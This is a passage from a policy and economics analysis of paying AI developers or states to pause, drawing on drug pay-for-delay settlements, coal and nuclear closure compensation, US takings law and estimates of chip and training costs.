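The delay depends on the buyer being able to avoid negotiating. If the owner could force the buyer to bargain, they would agree at once. The model also starts with an existing forest and leaves out the possibility that the prospect of payment would lead people to create new things to threaten, though in AI they could create many.

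### Drug makers paid to wait

Makers of brand-name drugs have paid large sums to companies that were preparing cheaper generic copies. A generic company challenges the patent, the patent owner sues, and they settle, with the owner paying the generic company to stay out of the market for some years.

The US Supreme Court's *Federal Trade Commission v. Actavis, Inc* (2013) concerned AndroGel, a drug sold by Solvay. In a 2006 settlement, Actavis agreed to keep its generic version off the market until August 2015, more than five years before the patent expired. Solvay agreed to pay Actavis an estimated $19–30 million a year for nine years, and a total of $72 million to two other companies. The companies said the money was for services, such as promoting AndroGel to doctors. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, said those services had little value.

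Actavis stood to receive between $171 million and $270 million. The dissenting opinion cites a study that estimated that litigating such a challenge costs about $10 million. A generic company also has to develop the drug, but the payment could still be far larger than the cost of becoming a threat. Actavis's threat was clearly genuine, because regulators had already approved its product.

A patent owner can afford to pay so much because competition lowers prices, which means the owner loses more than the generic company gains. The Court saw signs that patent owners sometimes pay more than the generic company would have earned by winning the case and selling the drug.

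The justices disagreed about whether such payments attract more challengers, and the majority thought they might not. The first company to challenge a patent can win 180 days as the only generic seller, which may be worth several hundred million dollars. Later challengers cannot get this and may have to wait about 30 months for approval. Paying the first challenger therefore removes the company with the most to gain from a challenge.

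Chief Justice Roberts replied in dissent that all companies that apply on the first day share the exclusive period. In 2005 the average drug that drew such challenges had 11 first-day applications, and some drugs have had as many as 16. He thought a large payment would attract still more. These figures aren't evidence that settlement money attracted challengers, because the exclusive period was valuable in itself.

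The generic drug makers' association said the ruling could reduce the number of patent challenges, according to Citeline's *Pay-For-Delay Deals May Be Smaller After Supreme Court Okays FTC Suits*. This is a further hint that companies had brought some challenges partly in the hope of a settlement. But the association represented companies that received these payments, so it had an interest in warning of bad consequences.

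The majority also cited scholars who say that, outside the drug industry, a patent owner almost never pays an accused infringer to settle when only one of them has a patent. Patent owners usually fear that paying one challenger will attract more. An AI closure scheme would offer no special reward to the first firm that threatened to build, so a payer should expect payment to attract more threats.

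### Buying a project to end it

A company can also buy a competitor's project and stop work on it. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) followed more than 16,000 drug projects over about 25 years to see how often this happened.

"Killer Acquisitions" compared drug projects bought by companies that already had a similar drug with projects bought by companies that did not. Two drugs counted as similar if they treated the same kind of condition in the same way. After the purchase, 13.4% of the similar projects showed signs of further development in a given year, compared with 17.5% of the others. The difference was largest where the buyer had few competitors or its patent had many years left, which is when a new competitor would cost it most.

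If purchases made only to stop a project explain the whole gap, they make up 23.4% of purchases of similar drugs and 5.3% of all purchases. A different assumption about how the remaining projects would have fared raises the share of all purchases to 7.4%. These two shares of all purchases amount to 46–63 purchases a year. The buyers were probably not trying to hire the scientists, since only 22% of inventors moved to the acquiring company.

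These purchases removed existing projects, but it is less clear whether they led anyone to start new ones. Cunningham and colleagues explain that the prospect of a sale will encourage new projects only if the seller gets more than the project would be worth on its own. They warn that it could also push researchers towards copies of existing drugs, because an established company would want to stop those.

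Their price data suggest that sellers did not get much extra for the threat they posed. Companies with a similar drug paid about the same as other buyers. Prices were available for only some deals, and a small premium could have gone undetected, but a large one should have been easier to see.

Other economists expect more entry in theory. A model by Pehr-Johan Norbäck and co-authors implies that purchases meant to keep out competitors lead entrepreneurs to put more effort into high-quality inventions. Weeds and a co-author (2012) similarly argue that lenient merger rules can encourage entry because they give a failing firm a way out. Both effects could be good when the product is useful, but when it is dangerous, the payer wants to avoid the extra entry.

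### Start-ups and laboratories

A start-up that announces a frontier AI project may be bluffing, like the factory owner. Anyone can announce a project, but training a frontier system takes thousands of chips and a skilled team, and a payer can ask for evidence of both. If the start-up has neither, the payer can safely ignore it. A team of well-known researchers is harder to dismiss, because investors might soon fund them. The start-up can also make its plan more convincing by buying chips, which may cost it much less than their full price because it can resell them later.

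Rasmusen's point about multiple entrants suggests that a leading developer wouldn't pay much to remove one start-up, because others would remain. But if a government fears a catastrophe that any one project could cause, stopping nine out of ten may leave much of the danger in place. The owner of the last project could then demand almost the full value of stopping them all, so every owner has a reason to hold out. If new projects can keep appearing, the government's payments may do very little to reduce the danger.

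An established laboratory that threatens to resume work after a pause is much more believable, because it has the chips and staff and would probably profit from starting again. Harstad's model fits this case fairly well, since a temporary pause is like renting a forest. Harstad finds that renting is inefficient for similar reasons to buying, and that the threat returns whenever the rental period ends. A laboratory that wanted to be paid again could use the pause to make restarting more profitable, for example by collecting training data.

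A government may also be slow to pay a laboratory that has already paused for its own reasons. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 required no payment, so a government had no reason to pay for them. In the worst case, a laboratory might resume dangerous work partly to show that it won't stay paused unless it is paid.

A developer's past statements about pausing also affect how much it can ask for. According to Felstead, Anthropic has said that it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. After that statement, it could hardly demand a large payment to join a pause that all its rivals had accepted.

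### States that ask for payment to stay out

The same reasoning applies to countries. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause to make it safer. A state that pauses can still win, but is less likely to if the other races. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, which harms both states.

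A state whose rival is pausing does best to pause too if:

C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))L / (1 − s) − 1

C is the harm from losing control, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and L is the rival's chance of winning if both pause. The safety level s is 0.85 for a state that races. B is (1 − s)/σ, where σ measures uncertainty about the technology, so racing improves a state's chances more when B is higher.

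In one case that Roussel and colleagues plot, two states are evenly matched, W is 1 and σ is 0.1. The formula gives a threshold of about 1.6. If a safe win is worth 100 points and both states think losing control would mean a loss of 300, each is above the threshold. A state whose rival pauses can expect 50 points from pausing and 33 from racing. It may say that it will race unless someone pays it, but carrying out the threat would reduce its expected score by 17 points.

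The threat is somewhat credible. If each state expects the other to race, both will race, and each can expect to lose 2.5 points. A state could try to exploit this by refusing to stop without payment, but it would lose as much as its rival if the talks failed, so it can't credibly demand much. If it could then verify that its rival had stopped, it would do best to stop too.

A state that is far behind has a stronger bargaining position. Suppose the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both pause, and nothing else changes. The leader does best to pause whatever the weaker state does, but the weaker state can now expect 15 points from racing and only 12 from pausing. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion". Their model contains no payments, but its formulas imply that the leader would lose about 43 points if the weaker state raced. Both would be better off if the leader paid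 the weaker state between 3 and 43 points to pause. The weaker state could ask for more than ten times the 3 points it gives up by pausing.

How much a state can demand thus depends on how far behind it is and how much it fears losing control. In the model, both states know and agree on how bad losing control would be. Real governments do not know how frightened their rivals are, so a state that privately wants a mutual stop might pretend to be unconcerned to get paid, much like the firm that hides its building costs. A speech to that effect would cost very little, but starting a large AI programme to make the same point would cost much more and add to the danger.

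### What antitrust law allows

In the United States, antitrust law makes it risky for AI developers to pay each other to stop, or even to agree on an unpaid pause. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they usually condemn agreements to limit output without considering the reasons for them. Felstead warns that a court could treat a joint pause as an agreement to limit output, since the developers would be agreeing not to make or release products.

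The legal risk depends on how developers arrange the pause. Felstead discusses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a safety test and others stop work on similar models. If each company decides for itself, the risk is low because there is no agreement. A formal agreement is much riskier, and separate contracts with a shared auditor fall in between. The commitments and penalties that would make a pause effective would also help prove that the companies had made an agreement.

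Developers could argue that a pause protects the public, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding and said price competition would endanger public safety. A court might treat catastrophic AI risks differently, but a company that lost could owe triple damages.

Payment would probably make the legal position worse. The appeals court in the Actavis case accepted that antitrust law typically forbids a company from paying a potential competitor to stay out of its market. It made an exception because Solvay had a patent, but the Supreme Court later ruled that even a patent did not make such payments automatically lawful. An AI developer that paid a competitor to stop would usually have no patent to rely on.

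Buying the competitor may be easier. Letina (2024) notes in *Killer Acquisitions and Beyond* that antitrust authorities hardly ever challenge purchases of start-ups. Cunningham and colleagues found that purchases of companies with drugs similar to the buyer's clustered just below the value at which buyers had to notify the authorities. A small AI start-up might therefore hope to sell itself to a leading developer without much scrutiny. A company with enough hardware to train frontier systems would probably be too expensive to avoid scrutiny.

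A law that required developers to stop at defined capability levels would largely remove the antitrust problem, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution, though unlikely soon. The Justice Department and the FTC are reviewing their guidance on cooperation between competitors, which could make some safety agreements less risky. A government that paid each developer separately would probably avoid the problem too, if the developers made no agreement among themselves. But antitrust law would then do little to stop a firm from threatening to build to get the government to pay it not to.

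## Could governments avoid the problem by refusing to pay?

Governments can decline to offer payment for closures, but courts may make them pay anyway. The Netherlands gave the owners of its most efficient coal plants ten years' notice instead of money, and Dutch courts accepted this. Germany agreed to pay €2.4 billion over its nuclear exit after its constitutional court found that the exit law violated the owners' property rights. It is unclear how American courts would treat an AI developer that the government ordered to stop.

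### A right to compensation as a standing promise

An owner who expects to win compensation in court has much the same reason to build as one who expects a closure payment. Project A, the hypothetical power plant with a 40% chance of early closure, was worth building if its owner could expect at least $40 million on closure. Suppose the government offers nothing, but the owner expects a 50% chance that a court would award the full $90 million of lost profit. The expected award is $45 million, so the owner builds if suing would cost less than $5 million.

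The court's method of calculating the award also matters. Project B costs $100 million and would earn only $90 million over a full life, so it isn't worth building if the court awards forgone profit. But if the court refunded the construction cost instead, the owner would collect $100 million on closure, and the project would be worth $103 million. The firm would then build the plant even though selling electricity could never have covered its cost.

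### The Dutch coal ban

The Dutch ban took effect on 20 December 2019 and gave the country's five coal plants different deadlines. Hemweg, the most polluting, had to stop by the end of that month. Amer, which could also burn biomass, had five years, and the three most efficient plants had until 1 January 2030. According to the European Commission's *Prohibition of coal for the production of electricity in the Netherlands* (2020), the government regarded the longer deadlines as "compensation in kind" because owners could keep making profits or convert their plants to other fuels.

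Two German companies, Uniper and RWE, sued. Uniper had spent about €1.6 billion on MPP3, a plant in the port of Rotterdam that began producing electricity in 2014. It accepted that the government could ban coal, but argued that doing so without payment violated the right to property in the European Convention on Human Rights. A district court rejected both companies' claims in November 2022. The appeal court in The Hague rejected Uniper's appeal in June 2025 (Gerechtshof Den Haag, 2025).

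Under the Convention, a state normally has to compensate owners when it takes their property, but not when it only regulates how they use it. Uniper said the ban would make its plant worthless and so amounted to expropriation. The court disagreed, because the law banned only the use of coal, and Uniper might still find a way to convert the plant. Even if the plant had to close, Uniper would keep a 79-year lease on a valuable industrial site.

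The court then considered whether the burden on Uniper was fair. It gave heavy weight to what ministers had said before Uniper made its final decision to build in April 2009. They had welcomed new coal plants, but only if the plants fitted climate policy. In 2005, the government warned that it might have to decide on capturing and storing a new plant's carbon dioxide within ten years of its opening. In 2007, a minister told parliament that emissions from coal plants would eventually be incompatible with the country's climate goals, and that companies should include the cost of carbon capture in their forecasts. Uniper's predecessor wrote in 2008 that it expected full-scale capture at the new plant to be feasible by 2020.

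The court held that a large energy company should have foreseen a ban if carbon capture failed, even though none of the statements the court cited mentioned one. It therefore treated the loss as a normal business risk, even assuming that the plant would have to close. It did not accept the state's argument that coal would be unprofitable after 2030 anyway.

This test favors governments because a general warning about a harm can count as notice of a measure that nobody has proposed. Uniper could cite a 2003 letter in which a minister wrote that anyone considering a coal plant had to be sure it could still run in 15 years. But its MPP3 plant will have run for about that long when the ban takes effect.

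### The treaty claims

RWE and Uniper also brought claims under the Energy Charter Treaty, which lets foreign energy investors take governments to international arbitration. They claimed €2.4 billion in total, according to *RWE's arbitration case against Dutch state over coal ban inadmissible* (2023) by SOMO, which campaigns against such claims. No tribunal decided whether the Netherlands owed them anything. Uniper asked to withdraw in December 2022 at the request of the German government, which had taken over its parent company.

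In July 2023, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that EU law left no valid basis for the arbitrations. RWE asked to withdraw its case that October, according to a letter from the Dutch climate minister to parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Minister voor Klimaat en Energie*, 2023). The ruling concerned investors from one EU country suing another EU country, so it would offer governments little protection against investors from outside the EU.

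Such claims can be worth bringing even if they will probably fail. The two arbitrations cost Dutch taxpayers €5.4 million. If the companies spent about the same, a chance of well under 1% of winning the full amount would have justified the expense. When Uniper lost its appeal in the Dutch courts, the judges ordered it to pay only €19,612 towards the state's costs, though its own lawyers no doubt charged far more.

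The possible award was also large compared with the cost of building. SOMO's *Dutch court dismisses damage claims by RWE and Uniper* puts Uniper's claim at €1 billion, although BNN Bloomberg (2022) reported that the company never disclosed a figure. If SOMO is right, Uniper claimed more than 60% of what it had spent on MPP3. By comparison, the highest bid cap in Germany's coal auctions was 11% of the benchmark building cost. A government that refuses to run a closure scheme avoids the scheme's payments, but it then has no cap limiting what it might owe if a company sues.

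### When the Netherlands did pay

Hemweg's owner, Vattenfall, received €52.5 million because its plant got no transition period. The law passed on 11 December 2019, and the plant had to close by the end of the year. Officials estimated the profits Hemweg would have earned, discounted them at 9.1% a year, and adjusted for redundancy costs and a tax advantage. Independent experts checked the assumptions. The payment was about €81,000 per MW, roughly 5% of Germany's benchmark cost of building coal capacity.

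The government paid again after it limited coal plants to 35% of their capacity from January 2022, which it had introduced only the month before. RWE is due €331.8 million and Uniper €165.3 million, and the European Commission decided in April 2026 that this was not state aid, according to MLex's *Dutch money for coal plant operators isn't state aid, EU Commission says* (2026). Power Technology reported that the three affected companies had asked for €1.9 billion. Uniper will receive about a tenth of what MPP3 cost to build as compensation for the temporary limit but nothing for the permanent ban.

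### Germany's nuclear exit

Germany's nuclear companies had more specific commitments to rely on. A 2002 law gave each plant a fixed amount of electricity that it could still produce. In late 2010, the government extended the plants' lives, and the energy company E.ON invested several hundred million euros because of this, according to FluxEnergie's *E.ON welcomes ruling by Federal Constitutional Court*. Within a year, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, parliament set a closing date for every plant.

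The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016) upheld most of the 2011 law but found that it violated property rights in part. The law did not ensure that companies could use nearly all of the electricity allowances they received in 2002, and it did not adequately compensate them for the rest. Clean Energy Wire (2016) reported that the judges also found that parliament should have provided for investments that companies made after the 2010 extension and then had to write off.

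Parliament responded in 2018 with a law offering up to €1 billion, but in 2020 the court found that the law did not meet its requirements. The two sides settled in March 2021. Vattenfall received the most, €1.425 billion, and RWE received €880 million. EnBW's share was €80 million, while E.ON got only €42.5 million. The companies agreed to withdraw all their lawsuits, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and the deadline for closing the last plants stayed at the end of 2022.

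Most of the money was for electricity that the companies could no longer sell, according to Greentech Media's *Germany settles nuclear phase-out legal disputes for $2.9B*. E.ON's share was for investments, and it covered only a small part of what the company said it had spent. Nobody would have made those investments to get the compensation. But the case shows that a government can create a claim against itself by encouraging investment and then changing its mind.

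### Alberta's negotiated payments

Alberta compensated coal plant owners without a court ordering it to. The Canadian province decided in 2015 to phase out coal power by 2030 and negotiated with three private owners. Srivastav and Zaehringer put the cost at a little over C$1 billion and give the risk of lawsuits as one reason for paying. Ontario, which stopped using coal in 2014, avoided this risk because a public company owned all its remaining coal plants.

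No court decided whether Alberta's owners had a valid claim. Settling may still have been sensible. For example, a government that thinks it has a 30% chance of losing C$4 billion is better off settling for C$1 billion. But later investors will learn from the settlement that even an untested claim can be worth a lot.

| Closure or limit | Notice | Payment | Main reason for the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
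| MPP3, Netherlands | 10 years | None | Uniper should have foreseen the risk |
| Hemweg, Netherlands | Less than 3 weeks after the law passed | €52.5 million | No transition period |
| Dutch limit on coal output | About a month | €497.1 million for RWE and Uniper | Lost profits |
| German nuclear exit | Up to 11 years | €2.4 billion | The law cut short earlier commitments |
| Alberta's coal exit | About 15 years | Just over C$1 billion | Negotiation, partly to avoid lawsuits |

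Alberta and Germany gave long notice and still paid. Long notice helped the Dutch government because ministers had also attached conditions to their support for new plants before the companies built them.

### US law on taking private property

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. Regulation can count as a taking even if the owner keeps the property. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, describes two tests. If a regulation removes all economically beneficial use of the property, it is automatically a taking. Otherwise, courts use a three-part test from *Penn Central*, a case about New York City. They ask:

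- how much of the property's value the owner has lost
- whether the regulation interfered with reasonable "investment-backed expectations", meaning what the owner could fairly count on when it invested
- whether the government's action had the character of a classic seizure, though Musser says it is often unclear what this means.

There are exceptions. The government can sometimes take property in an emergency without paying, and states have traditionally had more freedom to restrict property to protect public health.

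Chips are ordinary property, but a model's weights are harder to classify. Musser explains that trade secret law is often their only legal protection. The Supreme Court ruled in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets count as property under the Fifth Amendment. The case concerned data that pesticide makers had to give the government, and the Court required compensation for using data submitted while the law promised secrecy. That promise strengthened the claim, as a government promise also did in the case of Germany's nuclear plants.

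It is less certain whether the total-loss test covers trade secrets. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, an appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to disclose their formulas. One of the two judges in the majority thought disclosure destroyed the companies' property. The other thought the total-loss test applied only to land, but found that the law failed the *Penn Central* test.

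### What a developer could claim

Musser writes about disclosure rules, not pauses, so applying these tests to an order to stop AI work is conjecture.

A developer ordered to stop training would probably have the weakest claim. It would keep its chips, staff and existing models, and could still sell access to those models. An unfinished model would lose some value, but the developer might complete it after the pause. The claim would be stronger if officials had approved a particular training run and then stopped it halfway.

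An order to idle chips could cost much more because chips soon become outdated. If a $31,000 chip loses 30% of its resale value each year, it will be worth about $10,600 after three years in storage, and its owner will have earned nothing from it. The loss would be heavy but not total, so a court would probably decide the claim under *Penn Central*. Owners would have a weaker claim if they could still use the chips for permitted work or sell them to someone who could. If the government made them hand the chips over, it would be seizing property, and their claim would be considerably stronger.

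Deleting a model would destroy the whole value of its weights. A court would have to decide whether the total-loss test applies to weights, and whether to consider the model alone or the developer's whole business, as the Dutch court did with Uniper. If it considered the whole business, a developer that kept its training data and several other models would have suffered far less than a total loss.

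Even if the developer won, the court would have to put a price on weights that nobody normally buys or sells. If it used the cost of training, the developer would recover its money even on a model that customers did not want, much as a refund of construction costs rescued project B. If it used expected profits, the developer would receive little for such a model.

The government might avoid paying in all of these cases by showing that there was an emergency. This would be easiest if a model was already attacking computer systems, and harder if officials only feared that a future model might. A pause would also look less like an emergency measure if it went on for years. The Netherlands paid for sudden restrictions and refused to pay for slow ones, but an American government might find it easier to defend not paying for a sudden order.

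### The disputes over xAI and the Sanders plan

A related dispute began in December 2025, when xAI sued California over a law that requires developers to publish general information about their training data. xAI said the law would take its trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026, a federal court declined to block the law because xAI had not shown that the disclosures threatened any secrets, and xAI appealed.

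Unlike publication, which permanently destroys a trade secret but lets the company keep working, a pause would stop a developer's work and leave its secrets intact. A win for xAI would therefore help developers establish that their information is protected property, but it would not show that a pause takes that property from them.

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the federal government take 50% of the stock of major AI companies, which he describes as a one-time tax. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* argues that this would plainly be a taking, because the government would confiscate shares and gain control of the companies. A pause would leave the owners with their shares and their control, even if the share price fell. The article accepts that there are legitimate arguments for restricting some dangerous uses of AI.

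### The case for refusing and the case for paying

The Dutch state told the court in June 2022 that the case was about whether society has to buy off polluters when the state finally forces them to cut their emissions (Transnational Dispute Management, *Plea of the Dutch state about the coal-fired power stations*, 2022). Refusing to pay also avoids the overinvestment that full compensation causes, because investors who won't be compensated have to allow for closures they can foresee.

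The argument for payment is strongest where the government helped to cause the loss. RWE and Uniper said the Netherlands had invited them to build their coal plants. Refusal can also look arbitrary, since RWE will get €2.6 billion for closing lignite plants in Germany but nothing for the Dutch ban. An AI developer that built data centres with official encouragement could make a similar complaint, though encouragement alone was not enough for Uniper to win its case.

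Paying may also reduce lobbying against closure. Srivastav and Zaehringer describe coal plant owners as a highly mobilised political group that can block progress. Lobbying is less of a concern while the heads of leading AI companies are asking for a coordinated slowdown, but they might oppose an order that cost them billions. The Dutch parliament, though, passed its ban without paying owners for their consent.

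Avoiding lawsuits is a weaker reason to pay in Europe than it first appears. The German dispute lasted about ten years and the Dutch one more than five, but neither stopped the closures. In the United States, a lawsuit could overturn the closure itself. Musser explains that the court in *Philip Morris* struck down the whole law because it gave companies no way to claim compensation. But in *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court accepted a system that sent companies to arbitration first.

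Any American law that orders a pause should therefore include a way to claim compensation, even if the government intends to pay nothing. If a developer proved that the pause had taken its property, it would probably receive money, and the pause would continue. This would add little to the incentive to build, as long as the government paid only what the Constitution already required.

### Does an early warning help?

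The Dutch case suggests that an early public warning can weaken a later claim. GAVC Law's *Dutch court denies RWE, Uniper damages for coal phase-out* (2022) notes that the district court also relied on the conditions that ministers had attached to their support for coal. In the United States, a warning would be relevant to the owner's investment-backed expectations, but it would probably help the government less against a claim of total loss, because those expectations are not part of that test.

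AI developers' own leaders and staff have given plenty of warnings, but the Dutch court relied mainly on government statements. It used Uniper's own statements as evidence that the company had understood the government's message. The White House spent much of 2026 opposing a slowdown and supporting new data centres, so a developer that bought chips that year could argue that it had no official reason to expect an order to switch them off. A clear government statement that frontier training might have to stop would weaken that argument for chips bought afterwards.

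Warnings may do less to discourage building. Uniper committed €1.6 billion to a coal plant after years of warnings, perhaps because it expected the government to eventually put cheap and reliable electricity first. The court said that if Uniper had made that bet, it had done so at its own risk.

A warning can also make firms rush to build. Suppose the government announces that it will close any plant that opens after next year but exempt earlier ones. Project A is worth $120 million if it opens in time, so its owner will hurry to build it. If the government instead warns that every plant faces the same 40% chance of closure without payment, the project is worth only $84 million, and the owner won't build it. The exemption for earlier plants causes the rush, rather than any hope of payment. A cut-off date for compensation could have a similar effect if firms expected generous payments for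 anything built before it.

Refusing to pay may not prevent a rush to build AI models before a ban, because a model can earn back its cost much faster than a power plant. Suppose a government gives a year's notice of a ban, and a model that costs $500 million to train would bring in $600 million that year after running costs. The developer would train it even if it had to delete it afterwards without compensation. Shortening the notice to six months might halve those earnings and make the model unprofitable. But it would also give developers who had already invested less time to recover their money, which would strengthen their case for compensation.

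## Would AI developers build or expand in order to be paid?

Nobody has yet paid an AI developer to pause, so there is no direct evidence of how developers would respond. Judging by their costs, the response would depend on what the payment is for. A payment for each retired model would probably lead firms to produce models just to retire them, because a new variant costs very little. A payment for each chip could also lead to more building, because in a growing industry a price high enough to buy a working chip from a firm may also cover its replacement. Leading developers are already expanding very quickly, so most of the extra building would probably come from other firms.

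### What AI capacity costs and earns

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks spending on AI, estimates that buyers paid about $26,000 for an H100 chip, excluding the server, in 2025, down from $30,000 in 2023. At the end of 2025, Nvidia's newer GB300 provided 2.3 times as much computing performance per dollar as the H100. Across all the AI chips that firms bought, performance per dollar rose by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025.

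If an old chip were worth only what the same performance would cost new, it would lose about a third of its value each year, so a $26,000 H100 would be worth about $7,900 after three years. It could be worth much less. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) points out that data centres have limited power, and newer chips do more computing with it. Once an H100's electricity and cooling cost more than its output sells for, its resale value falls towards zero.

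Investors and analysts disagree about how fast this happens. In late 2025, the investor Michael Burry accused big technology companies of overestimating how long their chips would last, and estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. The research firm Alpine Macro thought such fears were overstated, according to Fortune (2025). Chip rental prices recovered in early 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that customers had already booked all the capacity coming online until August or September.

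Data centres cost far more than any single model. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion, plus $0.9 billion a year to run it. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses Epoch AI's data, puts the cost of the most expensive training run up to July 2026 at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times that of GPT-4's in 2023. This counts only the final run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went into the final runs for models it released.

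Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times that of a year earlier (Tully 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Its operating profit was $1.62 billion, excluding stock-based pay and some other non-cash costs. In the third quarter, revenue reached $16.8 billion and the adjusted profit margin was 11% (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye 2026) estimated that OpenAI was taking in more than $40 billion a year by August. OpenAI's reported accounts for 2025 show an operating loss of $20.9 billion (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Adding It Up*).

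Investors value these companies at many times their current profits. Anthropic's IPO in November valued it at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). Its value briefly exceeded $2 trillion when trading opened the next day (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). OpenAI's valuation in March was $852 billion (Your AI Reference, 2026).

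### Payment per chip

If a government offered $20,000 for any advanced AI chip, the price would be too low for anyone to buy new H100s to hand in, but dealers would buy older chips and hand those in. Laurent (2026), in *Used AI GPU Prices 2026*, lists refurbished A100s, the generation before the H100, at about $7,800, and cites a forum user who put used ones at $2,000–4,000. A dealer could make at least $12,000 on each. This would not add to the world's stock of chips, but the government would spend its money on some of the least useful ones.

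The government could pay by performance instead, at $20,000 for each H100's worth. An A100 has roughly a third of an H100's performance, so it would now bring in less than $7,000. But efficient new chips would become a cheap way to qualify. Dividing $26,000 by Epoch AI's relative performance figures for late 2025 gives these costs:

| Chip | Cost of one H100's worth of performance |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | $26,000 |
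| Nvidia GB200 | $14,800 |
| Nvidia GB300 | $11,200 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | $5,900 |
| Google TPU v6e | $4,400 |

The Amazon and Google figures are estimates of what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, so other buyers would probably pay more. A firm that bought GB300s and surrendered them unused would make $8,800 on each H100's worth of computing power. Google could collect more than four times its cost. To prevent this, the government would have to offer less than $11,200 for that amount of computing power, or less than $4,400 if Google could take part.

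Those offers would probably be too low to buy many working chips. If we assume an H100 rents for $2 an hour for 7,000 hours a year and costs $5,000 a year to power and house, it makes a profit of $9,000 a year. An owner who expected to use it for two more years would therefore want about $18,000. The owner could then spend $11,200 of the government's money on newer GB300s with the same total performance, install them in the same building and keep operating.

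Vattenfall gave up its five-year-old German coal plant at Moorburg for at most €57,000 per MW, when building another would have cost about €1.5 million per MW. Coal was in decline, so an existing plant was worth much less than a new one cost. In a growing industry, by contrast, firms keep building until an existing asset is worth about as much as an equivalent new one costs. An offer high enough to persuade owners to sell is then also likely to make it worth building more.

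Even a low offer can become too generous as chips get cheaper. At $5,000 for each H100's worth of performance, a developer that surrendered new GB300s would lose more than half of what it paid for them. But if performance per dollar keeps rising by 49% a year, an H100's worth of performance will cost $5,000 in about two years.

A firm that isn't sure of getting an offer needs a higher price than one that is. If the chance of an offer is 50%, a firm that bought GB300s and left them in boxes would need $22,400 for each H100-equivalent ($11,200 divided by 0.5). A firm that rented them out while it waited would need less, and might need very little as long as rental demand is strong.

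The government might instead pay owners each year to keep chips switched off. In another cost model, Epoch AI estimates that owning and running a one-gigawatt data centre costs $8.5 billion a year, or about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. An offer of $10 billion a year would therefore be enough to make someone build a data centre and leave it idle if they expected the chips to last seven years, but not if they expected them to last only three. The dispute between Burry and Alpine Macro over how long chips last would therefore matter to anyone setting the payment.

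In the first few months, a limited supply of chips would restrict how much developers could build in order to be paid. If manufacturers had already sold all the chips they could make, new buyers would mostly push up the price. That would make building for payment less attractive, but existing owners would also want more for their chips.

### Payment per retired model

The cheapest way for a developer to produce another eligible model is to make a variant of one it already has. Suppose the government pays $500 million for each retired model, which is about what a frontier training run costs, and a variant costs $100,000 to make. The payment would be 5,000 times the variant's cost. Both figures are assumptions, but if the variant cost ten times as much, the payment would still be 500 times its cost. Plants that made extra HFC-23 to collect carbon credits got back about 25 times what they spent.

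The rule could exclude variants and count only new training runs above 10²⁶ operations. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100 (about 10¹⁵ operations a second), a run of that size would take about 28 million chip-hours, or about 13,000 rented chips for three months. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $56 million. A firm that wanted a model only to retire it could skip the experiments, data work and safety testing that make up most of the cost of developing a useful one.

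Under the investment rule, an asset that earns nothing from customers is worth making if the payment is at least K/q, its cost divided by the chance of being paid. For the $56 million run, the minimum payment is $112 million if the chance is 50% and $280 million if it is 20%. An offer of $500 million would justify the run in both cases. A payment that covered all of a developer's research spending would exceed the minimum by even more, because final runs account for only about a tenth of that spending.

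A lower threshold would make qualifying even cheaper. On the same assumptions, renting chips for a run of 10²⁴ operations would cost about $560,000, and for a run of 10²² operations, less than $6,000. These costs will also fall as chips improve. If rental prices fell in line with performance per dollar, the $56 million run would cost about $25 million after two years.

The cost of paying developers to retire their models would grow even if none of them built more in order to be paid. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. At $500 million each, retiring them all would cost about $15 billion in 2027 and more than $100 billion in 2030.

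Many of those retirements would happen without payment, since developers often withdraw a model within a year or two, whereas a coal plant can run for 40. Developers may also keep a model after withdrawing it. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, so it could collect a payment for retiring a model and later put it back into service. Deletion would be more lasting, but an old model may be worth so little that deleting it does nothing to slow AI development.

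Developers might also postpone retiring old models. Suppose it costs $2 million a year to keep an old model available to a few customers, and the developer sees a 5% chance that the government will pay $500 million for it next year. The expected payment is $25 million, so the developer will keep the model running. It can do this with several models at once, and nobody outside the company would find it suspicious.

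### Payment for a whole firm's forgone profit

Paying a developer for the profit it loses would avoid most of these problems, since a useless variant earns no profit. But a frontier developer's lost profit is very hard to estimate. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would make about $7.4 billion in profit a year, or roughly half a percent of its $1.5 trillion valuation. If a year's pause reduced that valuation by 5% (an invented figure), the loss would be $75 billion, about ten times the annual profit. OpenAI made an operating loss in 2025, so a formula based on that year's profit would have paid it nothing.

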